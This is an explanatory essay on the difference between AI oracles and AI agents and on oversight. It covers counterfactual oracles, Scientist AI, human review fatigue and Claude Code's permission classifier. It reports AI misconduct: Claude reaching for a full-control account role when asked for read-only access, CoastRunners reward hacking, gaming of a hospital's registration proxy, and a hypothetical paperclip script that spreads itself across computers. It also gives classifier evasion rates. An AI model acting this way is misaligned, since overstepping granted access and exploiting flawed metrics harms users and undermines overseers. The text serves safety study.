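Another limitation is that the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody saw them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If investors saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

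One could instead look for a prediction that comes true once published. For this company, that prediction is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But just announcing that number would raise the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy to avoid influencing its own score in this way.

### Why plans are hard to score in secret

The counterfactual oracle works best for questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as next month's average wait under the current arrangements. It is much harder to use for questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work and the oracle's answer stays hidden, they must still test the treatment in order to score that answer.

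The hospital manager would have to do the same with her second desk. Whenever the forecast stays hidden, the hospital has to open the desk without knowing whether the system predicted it would help. She might accept this for a desk, but not for a proposal that could hurt patients.

A request for a plan is worse still. If the plan stays hidden, scoring it means having a machine carry it out without anybody reading it. The plan would then change the world, and the system would be rewarded for the change. This restores both arrows in exactly the cases where the oracle is rewarded, so in those cases the system would in effect be an agent with less supervision than usual. If the score came from the hospital's register, a plan to register patients two hours late would get the highest score.

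Designers could score a hidden plan by having a simulator predict its results, but then the system would learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The counterfactual oracle is therefore mainly a remedy for systems that make predictions. People can use it to evaluate their own plans if they are willing to try some of them without seeing the oracle's prediction.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits what the system can say. The designers write a list of permitted answers and leave out any that might lead to the system's release. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the system receives a score for each one.

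This makes it possible to ask about plans. The manager could write down fifty proposals, have the oracle pick one, carry it out and score the oracle on the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of research funding, where people fund the project the oracle recommends and another they pick at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better the recommended project does. The oracle can't put a manipulative argument in its answer, because the answer is only an item on the list.

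The oracle can still exploit a proxy, because the list only ensures that a person wrote every option. If one of the fifty proposals would delay registration, and the score comes from the register, that proposal is likely to win. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow judges to decide entirely subjectively which project did better, and an oracle rewarded that way would score well by picking the project most likely to impress them.

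Giving an answer can still make it come true. If people ask which share will rise the most and then buy the one the oracle names, the oracle may do best by naming whichever share its recommendation would lift the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely. Many plans are partly self-fulfilling in this way, since staff may work harder on a proposal that a respected system has endorsed.

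Longer answers bring back the danger the list was meant to remove. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half by itself, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share in the reward that follows. The method is safe only if people can check and reward each part before they ask for the next.

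Plans of any length have this problem. A plan with twenty steps, each chosen from 32 options, takes 100 bits to specify, and people often can't tell whether the third step is good until they have seen the seventeen that follow it.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Both of these oracle designs are meant to make a reward-seeking system harmless. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose training a system that has no goals that its answers could advance, which they call *Scientist AI*. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a component that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. They hope it could help researchers, check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and help design safer AI.

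Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a mathematical argument about the part that answers questions, which they call the Predictor. Given a statement y and background x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting from a prior (initial probabilities for every theory) and updating it on all the evidence in a fixed dataset. They call such a predictor honest, though it can still be wrong, because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of its computation, and never on the effects those answers will have.

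A language model trained to continue human text learns what people would say, including many things that are false, flattering or self-serving. The proposal therefore separates claims from facts before training begins. The dataset records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the dataset records as true only that the society made this claim in 2025.

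The truth of a claim becomes a separate, unobserved variable, which training must include among the possible explanations of any record containing the claim. Suppose a consultant's brochure says that a second desk halves waiting times. The brochure may say this because the claim is true or because the consultant wants to sell desks, and the predictor has to weigh these explanations against the rest of its data. A manager can then ask the predictor whether the claim is true instead of what a helpful assistant would say about it.

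Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn about facts this way because a single fact can explain many claims. If the desk works, that fact explains the brochure, the nurses' comments and the figures from three other hospitals, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. They also specify what the sorting of claims and facts must achieve, but give no algorithm for doing it.

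The sorting is one step that could reintroduce a proxy. A hospital register looks like a direct measurement, so the dataset might present its average wait of two hours as a fact. If patients had registered two hours late, an honest predictor would then learn something false about waiting times. To prevent this, the dataset would have to label two hours as the average *recorded* wait.

### Training that ignores consequences

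The second requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of the predictor's answers on the world never feed back into how it is trained. The predictor may learn to forecast those effects, but training must not reward it for causing them.

In practice, developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and don't add the results of its own answers to that dataset. If they later observe such results, they may include them as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new training run. The rule also requires developers to choose between saved versions of the predictor only by how well each fits the fixed data. A company that released the version its customers liked best would break the rule, even if every training step had followed it.

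This would remove both routes described above. Nobody rates the answers, so training doesn't reward flattery. The answers people read are never scored, so training doesn't reward self-fulfilling predictions either. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the predictor doesn't need a supply of hidden answers, because it trains only on existing data.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely. If the training objective rewards only accuracy, swapping both the futures and the predictor's answers shouldn't change the predictor's score. If the objective has a hidden bias towards one of the futures, the score will change.

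Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time, where a published prediction of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. A predictor could steer the point to position 5 by predicting "right" whenever the point is to the left of 5 and "left" whenever it is to the right. Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls towards 5 on one side must pull equally towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the point to 5 from every position, but it could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition protects only against goals that some symmetry of the world would move, and they leave open how many such symmetries a realistic case has.

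Even a predictor that gives no weight to its influence on events will affect them. One proposed response is to treat the release of a prediction as an action and ask the predictor what would follow from it. A prediction is consistent if the predictor would still make it after taking its release into account, as with the 10.5 for the imaginary company.

Several predictions may each be accurate if published. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of collapse if the published forecast is 5%, and a 90% chance if the published forecast is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so another criterion is needed to choose between them. In the proposal, a separate program chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Another option, suggested in the 2025 version, is to predict what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or has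 no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

### What the 2026 theorem bounds

A training rule could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of this. It assumes that a *guardrail* checks each answer before release. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harmful event specified by the designers, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers that pass this guardrail would still raise the odds of the event by more than a chosen limit.

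The theorem groups predictors by their *loss*, which measures how far they are from the honest posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, when the predictors are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If C could be a billion, the theorem gives no useful bound. The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

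Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail screens a mental health chatbot's replies, and a particular harm occurs only if the guardrail approves 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000 predictors would make all 10,000.

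They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a trained system's mistakes are often far from independent. If the predictor wrongly believes that some way of talking to lonely people is harmless, that one belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The paper acknowledges that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argues that it should be rare because it would conflict with the predictor's other beliefs.

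The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariance. Training that never rewards harmful effects does not directly favor predictors that cause them, so their share could increase only by coincidence. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof, which assumes only that C is finite. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

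The theorem also measures danger by the honest posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If a drug is toxic but the data contain no sign of it, a predictor that recommends the drug can still count as safe.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and the deliberate use of an honest predictor to cause harm. They also exclude the safety of agents built around the predictor, and say their guarantees don't prevent anyone from building such agents.

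The exclusion of honest mistakes matters a great deal because a proxy can be exploited even if the predictor has no goals. A manager who adopts the proposal with the lowest of fifty forecasts selects for forecasts that are too low. Consequence-invariant training does not affect this, because the manager makes the selection herself after training.

The designers also have to define the harmful event for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that held up against an optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because the predictor doesn't optimise against it. That defence is weaker if the guardrail checks answers from another system that does optimise against the definition.

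Another gap is that the predictor can have knowledge it doesn't express. Part of the network might pursue a goal of its own while the stated explanations look sound. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a part would either show up in the explanations or have to make many coordinated errors, which training penalises. They accept that this only partly solves the problem.

Dung and Mai, who compare Scientist AI with six other approaches to alignment, question whether it is practical. Developers currently train a model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it with examples and human feedback. Scientist AI calls for new architectures and training methods, and substantial empirical research is needed, they say, to find out whether it can be combined with the usual process. They also note that a mathematical guarantee may rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or apply to systems that perform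 too poorly for anyone to use. Developers may be unwilling to accept what Dung and Mai call the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer system. This tax could be high for a predictor that has to be trained from scratch on a relabelled version of the world's text.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it does not test the theorem or the claims about accuracy on a working system. It leaves for future work tests of the sorting of claims and facts, and of whether the predictor is suitably cautious. It suggests starting with a cheaper experiment, in which an existing language model is trained further on data that keeps claims and facts apart, to see whether it becomes more accurate and safer. Such a model would not meet the proposal's conditions, since it would already have learned to imitate people. But it could show whether a system that has read the consultant's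 brochure can tell the manager that the second desk probably won't help.

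## What is gained when someone else carries out the plan

If a predictor wrongly forecasts that a second desk will halve the wait, nothing happens until the hospital manager buys the desk. She can first ask a nurse or check another hospital's figures. A planning oracle's answer also has no effect by itself, but an agent that reached the same conclusion might already have ordered the desk.

Separating planning from acting gives people time to refuse a plan. A second program can also refuse it, and refusing doesn't always take expertise. A manager who knows nothing about queues can still reject a plan that turns patients away. In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who chose a planning oracle ought to understand exactly what they gain by passing its plans through a human, and admitted that he hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely. The benefit depends largely on whether the reviewer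 can tell a bad plan from a good one, and whether she still looks carefully after the first fifty plans.

### Plans that a reader can't check

A reader can sometimes check very little of a plan. In Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example, the full explanation for a pawn move is an enormous search tree. The player can see that the move is legal and doesn't immediately lose his queen, but he needs the program because he can't check the rest himself.

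People reasonably follow such moves anyway, because the program wins. A track record can replace an explanation when success is easy to recognise, as it is in chess. The hospital planner's track record would come from the register, where late registration looks like success. A good record would therefore be evidence that the planner predicts well, but not that the record measures the right thing.

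Other plans are much easier to check than to find. A program may have to compare millions of staff rotas to find one that works, but the manager can confirm in a few minutes that nobody is on two shifts at once. Plans that depend on how hundreds of people will behave over several months are usually harder to check, like the chess move.

The value of a review also depends on which plans reach the reviewer. Suppose the manager approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If one in ten of the plans she sees is bad, about 2% of the plans she approves are bad. If the planner has searched so widely that nine in ten of its top plans are bad because they exploit the register, two thirds of the plans she approves are bad, even though her judgement is no worse.

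It would probably be worse, though, if the plans had been selected for looking good. This can happen by accident when she sends a plan back and asks for another. If each new wording of a bad plan has an independent 20% chance of getting past her, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. The selection is more thorough when developers train the planner on her approvals, because the bad plans that survive are the ones whose faults she can't see.

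A forum post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, suggests that tools will tend to avoid this by choosing the answer separately from how to present it. That would keep the wording honest, but it would give no protection if the evaluator that chooses the answer has learned to predict approval.

### Reviewers who stop reading

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

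That number alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the dangerous request came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after they had answered fifty or more requests.

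The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was removing the approval step. But the decline within sessions is consistent with reviewers getting tired, and it is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on a person to approve a long series of small steps.

Users treat whole plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This is encouraging for planning oracles, where the user makes one decision about a plan instead of hundreds about its parts. However, a rejection shows only that the user wanted something else. People can often tell that a plan isn't what they meant, so reviewing plans should catch many literal misinterpretations. Proxy exploitation is harder to catch because the plan appears to deliver exactly what they wanted. The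 testers saw dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so the study doesn't show how many bad plans they would approve.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces the human reviewer. It checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In one incident inside Anthropic, the classifier caught Claude trying to use a role with full control of the account after someone had asked it to set up read-only access to billing data.

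This is good evidence that a separate check can stop an agent's mistakes, even when the agent does its own planning. But the classifier mainly checks for damage. Moving registration to a later stage is easy to reverse, destroys nothing, and affects only the hospital's own software, so this kind of check would probably allow it. The classifier can also be fooled. It missed 12% of the synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones.

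### Correcting a plan halfway

Even a good reviewer can judge a plan only by what is known before it starts. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of going as predicted. The whole plan then goes as predicted only 36% of the time. An agent that checks the result of each step and repairs four out of five deviations would get through all twenty steps 82% of the time.

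If each of the twenty steps can turn out in two ways, a planning oracle would need a plan with more than a million branches to prepare for every deviation in advance. It is usually more practical to tell the oracle what happened after each step and ask for a new plan. The oracle then has the same information as the agent, but the manager has twenty plans to review instead of one, and she may well read the last ones less carefully.

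*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, also argues that an agent has an advantage over an oracle even at answering questions, because it can look for the facts it is missing. A system that chooses its next observation based on the last one can learn more from the same amount of data. Similarly, researchers who examine a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a trial of fixed size would need.

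Feedback corrects wrong predictions much better than it corrects a wrong measure. If the second desk doesn't shorten the recorded wait because nobody is free to staff it, an agent that watches the register will notice and try something else. But suppose the agent has moved registration to a later stage, and some nurses keep registering patients at the door out of habit. The recorded wait stays high, and the same feedback leads the agent to stop them. If an oracle had only printed the plan for late registration, the plan might have failed because of the nurses' habit.

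The person who carries out a printed plan also gets feedback, and she can judge the results by what she actually wants. If the manager sees patients give up and go home, she can abandon the plan whatever the register shows. This advantage disappears if the oracle sends its plans to a program that just executes them. An agent with sound values would have the same advantage, and might notice the problem sooner.

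All of this is an argument about how the arrangements should behave, not a result from an experiment that compared them.

### When people act on an oracle's answers

A planning oracle comes very close to being an agent if its user consults it again after every step. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn Scientist AI, their proposed system without goals, into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the observations that follow. They treat this as misuse, and would rely on technical guardrails, security measures and the law to prevent it.

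In the forum discussion of their proposal, one commenter went further and said that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another critic gave the example of a program that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves.

A defender replied that a system's training, rather than what people do with its outputs, determines whether it is an agent. The defender later argued more precisely that a powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are the ones that will bring about a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, the agent has to change its outputs to get the same result. An oracle's answers instead depend on a standard, such as truth, that stays the same however people respond.

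Suppose the manager secretly decides to do the opposite of whatever the system advises. An agent whose goal is for her to open a second desk will advise her not to, if it has worked out what she is doing. A truthful predictor will give her the same forecast as before. The defender's argument seems right about predictors, as long as their forecasts aren't self-fulfilling. The defender explicitly excluded self-fulfilling forecasts, which consequence-invariant training addresses.

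But people often want to use answers very directly. Another commenter imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then putting it in. This raises the question of whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world towards some outcome when used this way. The defender agreed that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans, but thought this much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a loop. The person on the other side of the exchange thought it was plausibly, but not certainly, less worrying.

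Whether the defence covers a planning oracle depends on what the oracle predicts when it scores a plan. It can predict what would happen if the hospital *carried out* the plan, as Karnofsky's program does, or what would happen if the oracle *displayed* the plan to the manager. These differ because she may refuse the plan. The table gives invented figures for three answers.

| Answer | Cut in recorded wait if carried out | Chance that she approves | Expected cut if displayed |
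|---|---|---|---|
| "Register patients two hours late" | 2 hours | 10% | 0.2 hours |
| "Move registration to a later stage of the intake process" | 2 hours | 60% | 1.2 hours |
| "Open a second assessment desk" | 1 hour | 90% | 0.9 hours |

An oracle that scores plans as if the hospital will carry them out gives the vague and blunt wordings the same score, two hours, so it has no reason to prefer the vague one. Its ranking also stays the same if the manager becomes more suspicious. An oracle that scores the effect of displaying each answer will choose the vague wording. If the manager becomes more suspicious and her chance of approving that wording falls to 40%, the expected cut falls to 0.8 hours and the oracle switches to the desk. Its answers therefore change with her response, which contradicts the defender's claim about oracles.

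So a planning oracle can pass the defender's test and still rank late registration first, because it was asked which plan would most reduce the recorded wait and it answered truthfully. The defence rules out an oracle that works around its user, but acting on a true answer to a badly chosen question can still do harm.

The same defender described a spectrum of training, from systems trained on distant results, such as a company's share price over several years, to systems trained only on the answers themselves. Competent systems at the first end will almost certainly be powerful agents, while systems at the other end are much less likely to be. A planning oracle is some way towards the first end if its developers reward it for how its plans turn out, even if it never carries out a plan itself.

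The main critic agreed that there is a spectrum and that the proposed measures would probably reduce agency. A third participant pointed out that if the less agentic kind of training needs more computing power to reach a given level of ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

### A script for getting paperclips

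A truthful planner might also recommend giving up the separation between planning and acting. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* notes that the best plan makes the most effective use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be one in which the AI does the work.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the forum writer Veedrac imagines a very capable language model with no wants, no memory between questions and no goal beyond producing good answers. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short program. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs all the code.

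The owner reads the program, sees what it would do, and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one of the model's answers might have identified a need to coordinate all this activity and included code to do it. In that version, the programs spread across every computer they can reach, rewrite one another, and keep optimising for paperclips.

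Veedrac argues that the model could recommend an agent without having the goal of becoming one, because an agent is a good way to get paperclips. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend using another model. In the worst version of the story, a few lines of improvised code succeed only if a great deal goes right. But the first step, running code that a model wrote, is now routine for programming agents. In 2022, one reader noted that people were already connecting GPT-3, a much weaker language model, to their command lines.

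In one respect, the story supports separating planning from acting, because the owner had a chance to say no and could do so easily. Veedrac acknowledges that saying no would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the owner to run the code.

The story also shows that a plan can be short and readable but still impossible to review if one of its steps is "ask an AI what to do next, and do it". Someone who reads the script learns that it will ask a model for ideas and run the results, but not what those ideas will be, so they can't approve the consequences in advance.

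One commenter objected that many highly optimised answers are harmless. The most precise possible measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is still just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed, but thought this was because the answer comes from a narrow range of possibilities. A forecast of next month's average wait is therefore safer than a plan to reduce it, because a single number leaves much less room for something dangerous.

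Another commenter complained that it is misleading to imagine a system that plans everything before acting, because real agents have to think while they carry out their plans. Veedrac replied that the programs in the story do choose their actions one step at a time. If so, the script gets much of its power from the loop that begins when somebody runs it, and most of the danger comes from the decision to run it, which the owner still controlled.

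### Why the human step tends to disappear

An owner who reads every script before running it will get less done than one who doesn't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process can get when only part of it improves. Suppose a planner needs an hour to produce a plan and a manager needs an hour to review it. A faster planner can at most double the speed of the whole process while she still reviews each plan. Once the planner needs only a minute, removing her review would cut the process from 61 minutes to one.

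A human can also become a source of errors. In advanced chess, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

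This comparison is less convincing for plans whose purpose is hard to specify. In chess, everybody agrees on what counts as winning, so a player who is weaker than the program has little to add. The manager knows things about the hospital's goals that aren't in the request, and that knowledge is still needed even if the planner is faster or cleverer.

The pressure is still real, and Claude Code is a current example. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those users may also differ in other ways, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

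Many users had removed the approval step, at least in part, before the company did. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reports on an earlier Anthropic study suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users allow more autonomy with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as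 small. Interrupting takes less effort than approving every step, but the agent has already begun to act by the time the user interrupts.

*From AGI to ASI* predicts that the pressure to automate will grow. If AI makes most mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, so automating them becomes more valuable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the trend more simply to users wanting agents and companies making money by selling them.

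*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a forum post by a writer called Steve, argues that this pressure is a reason to draw a line at oracles. However safe a design is, somebody will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. A rule that the most general AI systems may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors would have some chance of checking it. Agreeing on how much impact an agent may have would be much harder. Steve also thought that a rogue employee could easily stop an agent from asking permission, but would probably find it harder to turn an oracle into an agent.

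Steve had low confidence in this argument when he made it, and he assumed that someone had already built a safe oracle. He later added a note that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking. He also drew a strict line between oracles and agents. When a reader asked about a voice assistant that can phone the hospital on request, he replied that it would count as an agent.

Another commenter doubted that the rule would hold, because an organisation that had profited from each previous upgrade would insist that the next one was harmless too. The commenter also warned that people might officially stay in the loop but make little difference in practice. A planning oracle whose user approves everything would satisfy Steve's rule, since it only puts pixels on a screen.

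## Whether removing internal planning closes the channel

If people stop reading plans before they take effect, a designer worried about the planner might remove it from the agent. An agent without a planner can't search thousands of plans and pick the one its evaluator overrates most. But "removing planning" can mean several changes, and they don't all close the same routes to specification failure.

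A designer can replace the agent's search with a *reactive policy*, a trained rule that chooses an action from the current situation without comparing possible futures. The designer can also train the agent so that no action earns credit for rewards that arrive at later steps. Other options are to move the planning to an oracle or to use only a predictor, with no planner.

| What the designer does | Route that closes | Routes that stay open |
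|---|---|---|
| Replaces the search with a reactive policy | While it works, the system no longer compares many plans by a flawed score | Training can reward exploits, and the policy may learn to look ahead |
| Trains without credit across steps | Training no longer rewards an action for the flawed scores it makes possible later | Exploits that pay off in one step, and actions that merely look good to whoever approves them |
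| Sends the planning to an oracle | A plan has no effect until somebody acts on it | The oracle's search exploits the same scoring errors, and the request may lose part of the aim |
| Uses only a predictor | No part of the system searches for plans | Users select among flawed forecasts, and training can reward flattery or self-fulfilling answers |

With an oracle or a predictor, another module or the user still searches over the options. A reactive policy seems to eliminate this search. If the hospital's system only reacted to the state of the waiting room, no part of it would search for options such as late registration.

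### A boat that needed no plan

People who play the computer game CoastRunners usually try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that researchers trained on this score, which they had assumed would reflect how well a boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

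Trial and error is enough to produce this behaviour, as it was for the robot arm that flipped its Lego block. A boat that moves more or less at random will sometimes turn back over a target that has just reappeared, and training makes that turn more likely until the boat goes in circles. The finished policy might be little more than "keep turning left at this speed". OpenAI doesn't explain how the agent chose its moves, so it may have looked ahead, but its behaviour didn't require it.

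DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that is hard to reach by chance. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns each position s a number Φ(s) and, ignoring discounting, rewards a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is the distance covered along the course, a boat that circles gets no net reward from shaping, because its gains and losses cancel.

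Suppose a boat race awards 10 points for each target hit, and the targets reappear. A boat that finishes the race hits 40 targets and scores 400 points. A boat that keeps circling in the lagoon earns 30 points per circle, so it is ahead after 14 circles, with 420. Because this advantage comes from the scoring rule, any method that is good enough at raising the score will tend to discover it, whether or not it plans.

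OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and training it on many similar games so that it picks up what racing games are usually about. All three remedies change what the agent learns from without changing how it chooses a move.

One advantage of a reactive policy over a planner is that it mostly repeats exploits that were already possible in training, so designers have some chance of seeing them before anyone uses the system. If the designers moved the targets after training, a policy that had only learned to turn left would keep circling an empty lagoon, while a planner maximizing the same score would look for another place to circle. How much this helps depends on how varied the training was. A policy trained on a thousand race courses may have learned a general habit of looking for somewhere to circle.

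### A policy that learns from a planner

A designer can also obtain a reactive policy by training it to imitate a planner. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, learns such a policy. During training games, a tree search chooses the moves, guided by a network that suggests moves and predicts who will win. Training then adjusts the network's suggestions to match how often the search visited each move. Afterwards a user can switch off the search, and the network still plays well from a single evaluation of each position.

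The same procedure would copy a planner's exploits, because the policy learns to prefer whatever the search overrates. In chess, training tends to correct such errors because the predicting output learns from the final results of games, which are not in dispute. But a hospital that trained a policy this way would probably take its results from the register. The search would favour late registration, the results would reinforce that preference, and the policy would keep registering patients late after the developers deleted the search.

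### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The remaining network may still plan after the search program is deleted. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's network with its external search switched off, to find out whether the network relied only on rules of thumb about the current position or also considered later moves.

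In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight by moving it to the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

To test whether a chess network uses information about future moves, researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied its internal activity for one square, at one layer, into a run on the original board. When they did this at a middle layer for the square where the third move would land, the average effect was equivalent to the probability of the correct first move falling from 50% to 13%. Among squares unrelated to the puzzle's key moves, even the most sensitive had, on average, less than a third of that effect on the log-odds. So the network was using information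 stored at the square of a future move.

Next they looked at how this information reached the decision. One component of the network often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and a single number controls how much. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18% would. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

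They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, so the other two experiments matter more.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles, out of about 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

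A chess network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but not in its final output. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted towards quieter, safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

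This makes inspection harder, because researchers who find planning inside an agent still don't know whether that planning determines the agent's actions. An agent might work out the honest way to do a task and then follow a habit of exploiting the score, or it might work out an exploit and not use it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela learned from a search, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its network developed some lookahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that had no planner to imitate. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model, and it learned the puzzle game Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

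The researchers trained probes to predict, from the agent's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes matched its later actions more closely, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

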